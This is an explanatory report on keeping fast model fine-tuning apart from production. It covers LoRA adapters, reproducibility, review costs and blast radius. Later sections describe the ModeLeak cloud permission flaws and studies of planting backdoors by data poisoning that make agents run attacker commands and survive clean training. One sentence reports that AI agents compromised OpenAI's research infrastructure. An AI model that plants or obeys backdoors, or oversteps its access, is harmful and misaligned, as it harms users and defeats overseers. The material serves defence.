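# Isolating rapid model tuning from production software

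## Model artefacts and the usual route from code to production

Isolating model tuning from production software means letting a team change and test machine-learning models freely in a closed environment, then strictly checking any model that leaves it for a live product. "Production" means the systems that serve real users. Software companies already have a careful route for getting code into production, in which a colleague reviews each change, automated tools build and test it, and the result must pass a final check before it can run. This route suits model-tuning teams badly because they make far more variants than they release, in files that no colleague can read.

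### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A language model consists mostly of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in rectangular tables called matrices. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A working model also needs a configuration file that records its dimensions, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the numbered pieces the model takes as input) and sometimes program code stored with them. A model artefact is all or any part of these stored files, including the weights.

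Long training runs sometimes fail, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and restart from the latest one. The finished model they hand on is also a checkpoint. Some checkpoint file formats can carry hidden program code along with the numbers. Even when a checkpoint contains no hidden code, engineers can't review it the way they review source code. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that no human can look through the weights and predict what the model will do. Testing helps only in part, since any test covers a small fraction of the possible inputs.

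Tuning, which most of the literature calls fine-tuning, is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour, usually in many short trial runs. The simplest form adjusts every weight, so each tuned model is as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 gigabytes per variant. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which most teams now use to address this problem.

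Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Full tuning learns a change to it, ΔW, which also has d × k numbers. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a new task requires is much simpler than its size suggests, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA, where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns.

The number r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. Training leaves W₀ frozen and adjusts only A and B, so that for an input x the layer computes

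h = W₀x + BAx.

B starts as all zeros, so the tuned model behaves exactly like the base model at the first step, before training changes it.

B holds d × r numbers and A holds r × k, for a total of r × (d + k). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. The small matrices for all the tuned layers make up an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an unchanged base model. Hu and colleagues cut the GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes with a rank of 4 and only two matrices adapted per layer. At that size, a hundred variants need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

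Whether an adapter learns as well as full tuning depends on the job. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full tuning on several open models. Adapters matched full tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when they were attached to all layers, but did worse when attached only to the attention layers, the arrangement Hu and colleagues had used. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model learns from a score for each answer, even rank 1 was enough. Adapters fell behind when the dataset held more information than they could store. They are therefore well suited to teaching a model a new style or a narrow skill, but less suited to teaching it a large body of new material.

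The same experiments are fairly typical of day-to-day tuning work. For each rank, the researchers did one training run at each of several learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights) and compared the results. Most of these runs were useful only for ruling out a setting.

Engineers can deploy an adapter separately or merge it into the base model. In the first case, a server keeps one base model in memory with many adapters and applies the right one to each request. In the second, an engineer adds BA to W₀ and saves the result, which runs at the base model's speed but is a full-sized file again. A separate adapter is of little use without the exact base model it was trained on, so approving it also means approving that base model.

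### A team with 200 adapters a week

A hypothetical company runs a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. Its tuning team has downloaded one base model from a public site. Every week the team trains 200 adapters on that model, varying the example conversations, ranks and learning rates, and releases only one of them to the product.

Storage is not an obstacle to working this way. Suppose the base model is the size of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Thinking Machines counted 0.70 billion numbers in a rank-256 adapter on all the model's layers. The count is proportional to the rank, so a rank-16 adapter has roughly 44 million. At two bytes per number, 200 of these adapters take up less than 18 gigabytes, compared with 3.2 terabytes for 200 full copies of the model. But the team has no easy way for a person to inspect 200 files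 of numbers.

The company can place controls in the sandbox, at promotion and during staged release. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, write, run and contact. The team can train all 200 adapters there without anyone's approval. Promotion is the decision to let one artefact move to a more trusted environment. A model registry, which stores model versions and their approvals, records this decision. Staged release exposes the promoted model to real traffic in growing steps, each of which can be reversed if the decision was wrong. All three controls limit the blast radius, which is everything a bad artefact can affect before someone stops it.

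### One code change on its way to production

Ordinary software takes a different route to production, the per-commit pipeline, in which engineers and machines review, build and test the software at every commit (a recorded change to its source code). Google has published an unusually detailed description of its pipeline. Suppose a Google engineer wants to correct how a billing service rounds refunds.

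The engineer writes the new code together with tests for it. Automatic checks run while the work is in progress. Some feed the program random inputs to look for crashes, and others scan the code for known bad patterns. The engineer then sends the commit, which Google calls a changelist, to a reviewer. Every directory of code has designated reviewers, and Google Cloud requires one of them to approve any change to it. The approval lapses if the author then alters the code substantially. On submission the automatic tests run again, and a single failure sends the change back. Engineers add tens of thousands of changelists every working day, so much of this process has to be quick.

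Review guarantees that someone other than the author has seen and agreed to the change, but not that the change is right. Tests add some assurance that it is, though only for behaviour that somebody thought to test or that the random inputs happened to reach.

The next step is the build, which translates source code into a program that a machine can run. The build happens on a central system isolated from the employees who request it. The system records the sources, dependencies and settings that went into the program, and this record of the artefact's origin is called its provenance. The provenance includes the program's digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The system also signs the provenance. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given identity or key vouched for a digest. A signed statement about an artefact,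 bound to its digest, is called an attestation. The build step links the program to the source code that the reviewer saw and makes any later change to the file detectable.

The build system packs the program into a container image, a sealed bundle that engineers replace whole rather than edit in place. The program runs as a job on Borg, which distributes Google's work across its machines. Each job has a service identity, in effect an account that belongs to the service rather than a person. Other services use that identity to decide whether to give the job data. Only the employees responsible for a service may start jobs under its identity.

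Before the job starts, it must pass an admission check called Binary Authorization for Borg. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, is the fullest public account of the check. Every service has a policy that lists what may run under its identity. By default, the code must come from the official repository, its provenance must trace back to human-readable sources, and its settings must have gone through the same submission process as the code. Borg's central controller issues the certificate that proves the job's identity only after consulting the check. A job that fails gets no certificate and does not start, even if the person who requested it is authorised to deploy. Google (2019) described the same rule for packages, in which the check rejects any that lack proper metadata.

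The check has to be automatic because Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025, *How Google Does It*). A separate process checks running jobs against the current policies at least once a day and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply. New versions reach Google Cloud's customers in waves, typically over a week.

### Why one person cannot change production alone

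Google first built the check against insiders, and against outsiders who take over an insider's computer. For example, an engineer might want the billing service to copy card details to an outside address. The engineer cannot add that code to the repository without a second person's approval. A version built on the engineer's own laptop has no provenance from the central build system, so Borg will not start it under the billing service's identity. Tampering with the official program after the build invalidates its signature. Changes to the job's settings also need review, and relaxing the policy requires a code change that someone else must approve.

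The engineer may be able to run the private version as a development job, for which Google permits fewer controls. This exception covers only jobs without access to sensitive data, so the private version could not access card details. The strictness of the pipeline therefore already depends on what a job can access.

The design has gaps. Two people who conspire can approve each other's work, and a careless reviewer can approve a bad change. Google does not always have the same review controls for each change that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports. In an emergency, an engineer can override the admission check but must justify it in writing, and the override is logged and reported to the central security team. Google gives no count of the attacks or mistakes the design has stopped, so the case for it rests more on the reasoning above than on measured results.

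AI now often writes the code that engineers review. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. By October Pichai was calling the percentage meaningless, because AI now affects all the code. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, Google's engineers submitted 30% more changelists in the four weeks after the company introduced Argon, its internal coding agent, and reversed a third fewer. That is a short period, and the figures do not isolate Argon's contribution. Engineers' approval may also mean less than it did, because an engineer who instructs an agent and then approves its code may be the only person who has seen the change. The company can guarantee that two people see every change only if it counts that engineer as the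 author and asks somebody else to review.

### Faults and compromises

An artefact is faulty if it is bad by accident, and compromised if an attacker altered or built it. Chaudhuri and colleagues make much the same distinction for software in general. Log4Shell was a fault in Log4j, a logging component used in millions of Java applications and devices. Its developers had innocently added a feature that let outsiders run code on other people's machines. In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, intruders planted malicious code in the update process of widely used network software.

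A training mistake and deliberate tampering can look identical from outside a tuned model. A customer-service assistant might start to promise refunds that the company does not give because someone mislabelled the example conversations, or because someone swapped the adapter file on its way to the server. Comparing digests exposes the swap but not the mislabelled data, since the adapter trained on that data is the file the team meant to ship. Testing may well catch that adapter, but an attacker who knows the tests can build one that passes them. A company therefore needs both kinds of control, and the per-commit pipeline supplies both for code.

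In principle, models could follow the same route to production as code. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat a training run as the build, the training code and datasets as its sources and dependencies, and the finished model as the package. Applied literally, this would require a colleague to review the inputs to each of the 200 adapters before the team could try any of them on a protected service. In its account of the admission check, Google says that iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis are not well suited to human review before deployment. For this work, it relies instead on "alternative controls", which it does not describe.

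## Why per-commit build and review fits model tuning poorly

The per-commit pipeline rests on five premises about software:

1. The source code that a colleague reviews determines the program that runs.
2. A build is short, cheap and repeatable.
3. A reviewer can read a change and judge its effect.
4. Changes are few enough for the available reviewers.
5. Tests give a stable pass or fail.

Tuning strains all of them, though not equally. A team can fix some of the problems by working more tidily or accepting slower training, but reviewers still won't be able to read the weights, and 200 separate reviews a week will still take a lot of their time.

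### Whether the reviewed source determines the model

A compiler translates source code by fixed rules, so an engineer who has read a billing service's code knows a good deal about the program that will run. A tuned model depends on its data and settings as well as its training code. The team that trains 200 adapters a week for its chat assistant may run the same code every time and change only the example conversations, the rank and the learning rate, so a colleague who reviews the code can't see how one adapter differs from another.

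Chaudhuri and colleagues give several reasons why it is hard to treat the data and settings as source code too. Tools for versioning datasets are less mature than those for code, and most datasets are huge. People clean, copy and extend a dataset without giving it a new version number, so two runs labelled with the same dataset may have used different examples. Training also tends to involve improvised steps across several systems, which nobody records in one place. An engineer might filter the conversations by hand, train for an hour, lower the learning rate and carry on from the last checkpoint, leaving no script that would repeat the process. And because long runs are expensive to restart, many training libraries let engineers add data or code to a job that is already running.

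Most of this is habit, which a team can change by storing each dataset under its digest, putting every step in a script and banning changes to running jobs. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers fixed the versions of all 129 software packages, recorded a digest of the dataset and set the random seeds. They still declined to promise that a second run would produce the same weights bit for bit. Instead, they ran each arm of the experiment with three different seeds and looked for effects that were consistent across them.

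### Why the same inputs can give different weights

Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the examples and to set the starting values of an adapter's A matrix. A seed is the number from which a generator computes its whole sequence, so fixing the seed ought to fix the sequence. That works only as long as the hardware stays the same. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that each type of chip comes with its own generator, so one seed leads to one sequence on an ordinary processor, another on an Nvidia GPU and a third on Apple's. (A GPU is a chip that does thousands of calculations in parallel.)

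Rounding causes a subtler problem. A computer stores each number with a limited count of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in single precision, a common format that keeps about seven significant digits:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

In the first sum, the computer rounds away the small number before subtracting. During training, hundreds of units within a GPU each compute part of a sum and add it to the total as soon as they finish. The order in which they finish varies from run to run, so the last digits of the total vary too.

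These differences start out tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), reruns of one configuration with the same seed differed by up to about 0.02 nats even when training was stable. Nats measure the error that training tries to reduce, and 0.02 nats is a difference of about 2% in the probability the model gives to the correct answer. In less stable runs, the same variation could decide whether training stalled. The experiments used an unusual method that stores each weight in a single bit, so adapters may vary more or less.

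Changing the hardware adds further differences. A chip that multiplies two numbers and adds a third may round once or twice, depending on how the compiler translates the code. Apple's GPUs treat the very smallest numbers as zero, whereas Nvidia's keep them by default. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists splitting a model over different numbers of GPUs among the most serious unsolved causes of varying results. It also examines a problem peculiar to reinforcement learning, where one program generates the model's answers and another adjusts its weights. The two programs calculate noticeably different probabilities for the same words, which can impair learning because the method assumes that the answers came from exactly the model it is adjusting.

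### The price of an exact repeat

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, two goals that people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. A bitwise reproducible one also gives the same result, to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. Determinism is enough for a company that wants to rebuild its own models on its own servers, but an outside auditor with other machines needs bitwise reproducibility.

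Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry. It is slower, though. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for a model's attention layers, has a deterministic mode that makes the GPU's units wait to add their results in a fixed order. This slows the backward pass, the stage that works out how to adjust the weights, by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues found a schedule that makes this stage up to 1.28 times as fast, which recovers part of the loss. A whole training run slows down less, since attention is only part of the work and making the other parts deterministic slows them only a little.

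Full reproducibility takes much more computing time. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone can repeat any step of its training on a consumer machine and compare the result bit for bit. They fixed the order of every sum and every batch of data, and made each random number depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence. They published the dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a digest for each step. Repeating the entire run on one such machine isn't feasible, so they expect many auditors to check individual steps. On six servers, training ran at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary optimised software, which would reduce the assistant team's runs from 200 a week to 40.

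The team could train all 200 adapters the fast way, choose one, and repeat only that one with exact methods. Even if the repeat cost five times as much as a normal run, it would add just 2.5% to the week's computing bill. The repeated adapter would differ slightly from the original, so the team would have to test and release the repeat and discard the original.

An exact repeat proves that a file came from the declared data, code and settings. According to Donaghy and colleagues, this could expose an attacker who had slipped undisclosed examples into the training data. They accept that it does not remove biases from a model. Someone still has to judge the quality of the declared data.

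### Builds that last for days

When a code build fails, the engineer corrects the mistake and starts another with little delay. In *Automating ML Model Development at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues describe much longer waits in Google's advertising business. Their system, Heinzelmaennchen, automatically changes the code of existing advertising models, trains the new versions and compares them with the originals. Experiments that ran to the end took a median of 46 hours if the new model met its targets and 73 hours if it didn't. The most popular kind of automatic search for good settings took 180 hours on average.

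If a reviewer asks for a small correction after such a run, making it takes several more days of computing. Engineers are tempted to alter a job in progress to avoid this delay. Small adapters can train much faster, so the problem is less serious for the assistant team.

The training software also changes between runs. When a baseline model is very old, Heinzelmaennchen may retrain it before making a comparison, because later software changes could distort the result. Nearly a quarter of all experiments used a procedure that only retrains a model, which users commonly do to check that they can reproduce it or to look for a bug. In ordinary software, an engineer would seldom spend days checking whether month-old source code still produces the same program.

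### What a reviewer can read

*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande) argues that a change to training data can matter as much as a change to code. It is also harder to review, because datasets can hold billions of data points. Tuning datasets are far smaller but still too big to read. Suppose the team trains each adapter on 5,000 conversations of 200 words each. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 67 hours to read all one million words, and in half an hour would get through less than 1% of them.

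If the team stores its datasets properly, the reviewer can read just the changes since the last run. Reading fifty new conversations would take 40 minutes and is worth doing to catch mislabelled or improper examples. It still tells the reviewer less than reading code would. A reviewer of a billing service can work out what refund the new code would give for a sample order, but nobody can work out from fifty conversations what the adapter will tell a customer whose complaint resembles none of them.

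### How many runs teams make

Wang and colleagues say that their system for Google's advertising business creates on the order of 10,000 experimental variants a year. Their detailed results, for April 2023 to October 2024, cover 9,648 experiments and 91,261 models. There are far more models than experiments because a single search for good settings may train dozens of models. One type of search produced 82,012 models, about 71 per experiment. Only 15.1% of experiments yielded a model good enough to consider launching, and the system contributed to a little over 50 launches. That is roughly one launch for every 190 experiments or 1,800 models.

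The totals suggest that 200 adapters per release is a realistic ratio, though they include many experiments that users cancelled or set up wrongly. These models also rank advertisements rather than generate replies to customers.

Uber's problem is instead the number of training jobs. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports over 20,000 a month in 2025. Uber's *From Predictive to Generative* had already reported more than 5,000 models in production, and the company retrains many of its models daily or weekly. Many of the jobs must therefore be routine updates, and a good share of the results may reach users. Reviewing each job for half an hour would take 10,000 hours a month, the full-time work of more than 60 people.

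The number of people available to set up and watch training runs limits how many a team can attempt. AI agents are loosening that limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company's records began in January 2025, though its computing capacity had also grown. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* covers figures OpenAI released in November. By October, agents were completing, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs.

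OpenAI's agents were less successful at launching runs, succeeding 35% of the time, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). By then, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per day. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

These figures count research tasks, not tuned models, but they suggest that the number of trial runs could grow faster than the number of people who can review them. Those reviewers must also check the agents' work, which TechRadar notes can need substantial correction even when it looks finished.

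### The cost of 200 reviews

Suppose the assistant team did ask a colleague to review every run before it started, and each review took half an hour:

200 runs × 0.5 hours = 100 reviewer-hours a week.

Those 100 hours would occupy two and a half people full time. The team releases one adapter, so 99.5 of the hours go to adapters it discards. Waiting for reviews also slows the team, since the result of one run often determines what it tries next. If each review takes a day, five dependent runs take at least a working week.

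This total may be too high, because runs that differ only in a number don't need separate reviews. A reviewer could approve a range of ranks and learning rates once, and the team could then try every combination, much as a single Google Ads search covers dozens of models. If the 200 adapters fell into ten such groups, the total would drop to five hours. But grouping works only when the team can describe the variations in advance, so it doesn't suit an engineer who reads the worst answers from the last run and writes new conversations to correct them.

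The 199 rejected adapters are never used to serve customers, so reviewing them adds almost nothing to the product's safety, however little effort each review takes. It can still improve the team's experiments.

### Tests without a stable result

A code test normally gives the same result each time, so Google can send a change back after a single failure. A chat assistant usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an adapter wrongly promises a refund in 2% of its answers to a certain question. One test of that question will miss the fault 98% of the time, and ten tests will all miss it 82% of the time. Grzelak and colleagues therefore warn that a few favourable results offer less assurance for a model than for ordinary code.

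Engineers can switch off the random choice of words, but the answers may still vary. A server handles several requests together, and the number in each batch changes how the GPU groups its additions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines identified this as the main cause and wrote replacement code that gave identical output in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model. The replacement cut the amount of text the server could produce by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the loss to about 34%.

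Repeatable answers make a test result stable only for the exact questions tested, and a slightly different wording may still expose a fault. Uber adds that a model can do well on stored data but fail in live use because the incoming data has changed. A company therefore has to decide from samples how often a model may fail, which is a statistical judgement rather than a pass or fail.

### The case for reviewing every model

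Some engineers at Google have argued for more review. In *The ML Test Score*, Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017) list 28 checks for deciding whether a machine-learning system is ready for production. One is that every model specification, meaning the code and settings that define a model and its training, goes through code review and into a repository. They acknowledge that engineers are tempted to skip this step to save time. They insist on it partly because, when a model goes wrong in production, the people who respond have to know exactly what code produced it.

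The assistant team could easily have this problem if one engineer cleans the conversations with a private script and the resulting adapter wins the week's comparison. Six months later, the company changes its base model and has to train the adapter again, but the engineer has left and nobody can find the script. Programmers call such deferred work technical debt.

A mistake that makes bad runs look good would be worse. If test questions slip into the training data for a few runs, an adapter that memorised them will probably get the best of the 200 scores and be picked. A reviewer who saw the data beforehand might have caught the leak.

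Much of this is a reason to keep records, which takes far less work than review. The sandbox can automatically log the code version, dataset digest, settings and seed of every run. That would have preserved the private script, as long as the sandbox blocked any job whose code it had not stored. Catching the leaked test questions would also require a second reader or an automatic comparison of the training data with the test set.

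### Reviewing the shared code and the chosen adapter

Reviewing changes more selectively keeps most of the benefits of review. The ordinary per-commit pipeline handles the code that all the runs share, including the training program and the data pipeline (the programs that collect, clean and divide the conversations). Inside the sandbox, engineers can freely vary the settings and the choice of examples. The company checks an adapter's data, settings and behaviour only when the team wants to take it out of the sandbox.

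The assumptions behind per-commit review fit the shared code well. Colleagues can read it, it changes much less often than the settings, and engineers can write stable tests for parts of it, such as the function that removes customers' names. Reviewing it is also worthwhile because one mistake can spoil all 200 adapters. If the team makes ten changes a week to the shared code, each takes half an hour to review, and a reviewer spends four hours on the adapter the team wants to release, review takes nine hours instead of 100.

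Google's advertising business works in roughly this way. Engineers write a modelling change once, as a reusable recipe, and the Heinzelmaennchen system applies it to many models without human involvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the automatic edits are hard to read and unfit to launch as is. When one of these produces a promising model, a person writes the change properly into the model's code. One team with more than 70 production models launched five times as many changes of certain kinds after adopting the system. Wang and colleagues give no comparable figures for faults that reached users, so their results are stronger evidence of the arrangement's speed than of its safety.

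Uber had made less progress with training code by late 2025. Its safety work had focused mostly on data, and the company listed AI-assisted review of training and data-processing code among its next steps.

### When free trial runs are unsafe

The selective arrangement is safe only if a trial run can do no harm before its result leaves the sandbox, which is not the case when the run can reach production data. Suppose the team tunes on real customer conversations, and the job's account can also read the database behind them. A faulty or malicious script could copy out card details in the first minute. Checking adapters as they leave the sandbox would not help, since the team might never submit that run's adapter for release. A tuning team can safely have the freedom that Google gives development jobs only if, like those jobs, its runs cannot reach sensitive data. Meeting this condition may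 take extra work because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues note, the usual sandboxing techniques are harder to apply to the specialised hardware used for training.

AI agents working in a research environment can also do harm there. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Checks on finished models would have come too late to prevent the compromise or the disruption that followed.

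Tuning work can leave the sandbox in ways that are easy to overlook. Google's advertising teams need live experiments on real users to find out whether a promising model helps the business, so the strict check has to come before the experiment. An adapter also leaves the sandbox when an engineer lends it to the support department for a demonstration, and a trial model's answers leave it if another team trains on them.

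When a model never stops training, there is no obvious point at which to check it. Google's advertising models learn continuously as new data arrives, and Uber's daily retraining is nearly continuous. If people reviewed every update, they would again have too many to review. The company needs to check each new version automatically and have people review the code, the data sources and the limits on how the model may change.

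## What a faulty or compromised model can reach

How freely a team can tune depends on how much damage one bad model could do. An adapter that nobody opens can do none. If someone loads the same file on a server that can read the payments database, it might expose customers' card details. If another team uses it to write training examples, its faults may turn up in a different model that customers do use. A model's blast radius therefore has four parts:

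1. Access: what the job or server that holds the model may read, write, run and contact.
2. Consumers: the products and people that use the model's output.
3. Descendants: later models that someone builds from its weights or trains on its output.
4. Time: how long the model stays in use.

### Cutting each part separately

The adapter from the earlier example wrongly promises a refund in 2% of its answers to a certain question. If 500 customers a day ask that question, ten of them receive a false promise each day, or 300 in a month if nobody notices.

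The company can shorten the time the adapter is in use by having someone check a sample of answers every day. If it withdraws the adapter after three days, the total drops to 30 false promises. It can also limit the consumers by giving the new adapter to a tenth of customers at first, which leaves one false promise a day. The fault then takes longer to notice, so the two reductions don't simply multiply. Limiting consumers also means the support desk can't use the adapter to draft emails just because it was approved for the chat product.

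The harm a faulty model can do depends on what it can access. If the assistant can pay refunds itself, it can pay one that it should never have promised. The company could let the server read only the logged-in customer's orders and require a person to approve any refund above a small sum. These limits wouldn't fix the adapter, but they would stop it from paying large refunds by itself.

The team can keep a fault from passing to later adapters by starting each one from the original base model and training it only on conversations that people wrote. The fault then ends when the company withdraws the faulty adapter. If the team continues training from that adapter, next month's release may make the same false promises.

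Withdrawing a faulty model quickly works well against false promises, because they accumulate day by day. It does little against a compromised model that copies a database in its first minute, and it doesn't fix models that have already learned from the bad one. The company therefore has to limit in advance what a model can access and which other models can learn from it.

### How a file of numbers gets access to anything

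A model's weights can reach a database or other system only through code. That code may be included in the model's files, in which case it runs with the permissions of whatever job opens them (a later section covers this). Or it may be surrounding software that acts on the model's text, as when an AI agent writes a command and a computer runs it.

The service identity under which the job or server runs limits the damage a bad model can do. To find out what the model could reach, an engineer should start by listing that identity's permissions.

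### ModeLeak: what one tuning job could read

*ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, shows how much a compromised model can reach. Unit 42 found two weaknesses in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for training and running models, and demonstrated both in its own test project. Google has since fixed them.

On Vertex AI, a customer keeps its data and model registry in a project, a set of cloud resources with its own permissions. Tuning jobs and deployed models run in separate "tenant projects" attached to the customer's project. This separation did not fully isolate the customer's project from tuning jobs. A job has to fetch its training data and deliver the finished model, so it ran under a service identity with permissions in the customer's project.

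Those permissions were far wider than the task required. The identity could list every service account in the project, read, create, change and delete every storage bucket, and read all the tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The platform also let customers supply their own code for a tuning job, which ran under the same identity, so anyone with just the permission to create these jobs gained all the others.

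At the assistant company, a tuning job needed only to read one folder of conversations and write to one folder of adapters, but these defaults gave it access to the whole project. An engineer who was allowed to start tuning jobs but not to see customers' payment records could therefore have written a job that read the records and passed them on. An intruder who took over the engineer's account could have done the same.

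For the other weakness, Unit 42 imagined an attacker who uploads a malicious model to a public site, and a data scientist who imports and deploys it. To test this, the researchers altered a model package so that it ran their code when deployed. The code ran under a different identity, which had only read permissions in the tenant project. The researchers tried to create, change and delete things there and failed each time.

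With read access alone, the identity could see the groups of machines that ran the customer's other models and open the storage where the platform kept copies of them. The researchers downloaded every deployed model in the project, including the adapters of tuned language models, which Google's console would not let a customer export. Read-only access protects models from sabotage but not from theft, and adapters are small enough to copy quickly.

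A strict check on finished models would have come too late for the tuning job, and it would have stopped the malicious model only if the company also applied it to test deployments. Unit 42 recommended separating test and production environments and letting very few people deploy models to a project that holds sensitive ones. If the data scientist had tested the downloaded model in an otherwise empty project, there would have been nothing there to steal.

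Google's fixes closed these two holes, but researchers kept finding broad default permissions in newer parts of the platform. In January 2026, the security company XM Cyber reported that users with minimal permissions could take over powerful service identities through two other Vertex AI features. Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and left the defaults in place. In March, Unit 42 described a similar problem with deployed AI agents. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker could use an agent's default permissions to extract the credentials of its service identity. Google then explained in its documentation how the platform uses these identities. It now advises customers to replace the default identity with their own, granting only the permissions the agent needs, as Abinaya (2026) reported for Cyber Security News. A tuning team can do the same for its jobs,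 but it shouldn't assume the platform has already limited their permissions.

### Building on a compromised base model

A model's access depends on the machine it runs on, so a company can change it in an afternoon. Models derived from it are harder to control because they may belong to other teams or companies. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j component, was slow to repair because Log4j often lay deep inside other software, as many as twelve layers down according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. Models form similar chains when teams tune them, merge them and use them to write data for other models.

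The assistant team's 200 adapters all depend on one downloaded base model. Adapter training doesn't change the base weights, so anything an attacker hid in them remains, and an adapter can at most change whether it affects the model's output.

An attacker might have hidden a backdoor in the model, which makes it behave normally until a trigger appears in its input and then do something the attacker chose. One way to plant a backdoor is to publish poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to include them in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Researchers used to assume that attackers needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

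Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

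With 100 documents, the backdoor failed. With 250, it worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), so the attacker's share of the 13-billion-weight model's training data was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%.

The same pattern held in tuning. Souly and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A tuning team therefore can't count on a large clean dataset to offset a few poisoned conversations.

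Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and developers train a pretrained model in several more stages before releasing it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether one would survive realistic later stages.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works by writing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command.

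The agent had 32 tries at each prompt containing the trigger, and the attack counted as successful if the agent produced the command at least once. For the largest model and the more effective of two triggers, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. After the third stage, the smaller models' rates were 51.9% and 13.1%, so the backdoor was more reliable in larger models. The other trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. Allowing 32 tries raises the measured success rate, but an attacker gets many tries if the agent has many users.

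Normal testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command.

The poison here was about 100 million tokens, far more than 250 documents. But the attack still succeeded occasionally with 0.0005% of the data, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Together, the two results suggest that a few hundred documents could leave a weak backdoor in a finished agent, but they don't show that so few could leave a dependable one.

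The assistant team's position is closer to an experiment in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which put a backdoor into a model and then tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The tuning weakened the backdoor, but it still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one tuned from a clean base, a difference too small to raise suspicion.

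Deliberately removing a backdoor works better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for defenders who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The defender trains a second, known backdoor into the model and then trains it out again, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger survived but now set off the new backdoor's action. Training out the second backdoor then removed almost all the surviving backdoors.

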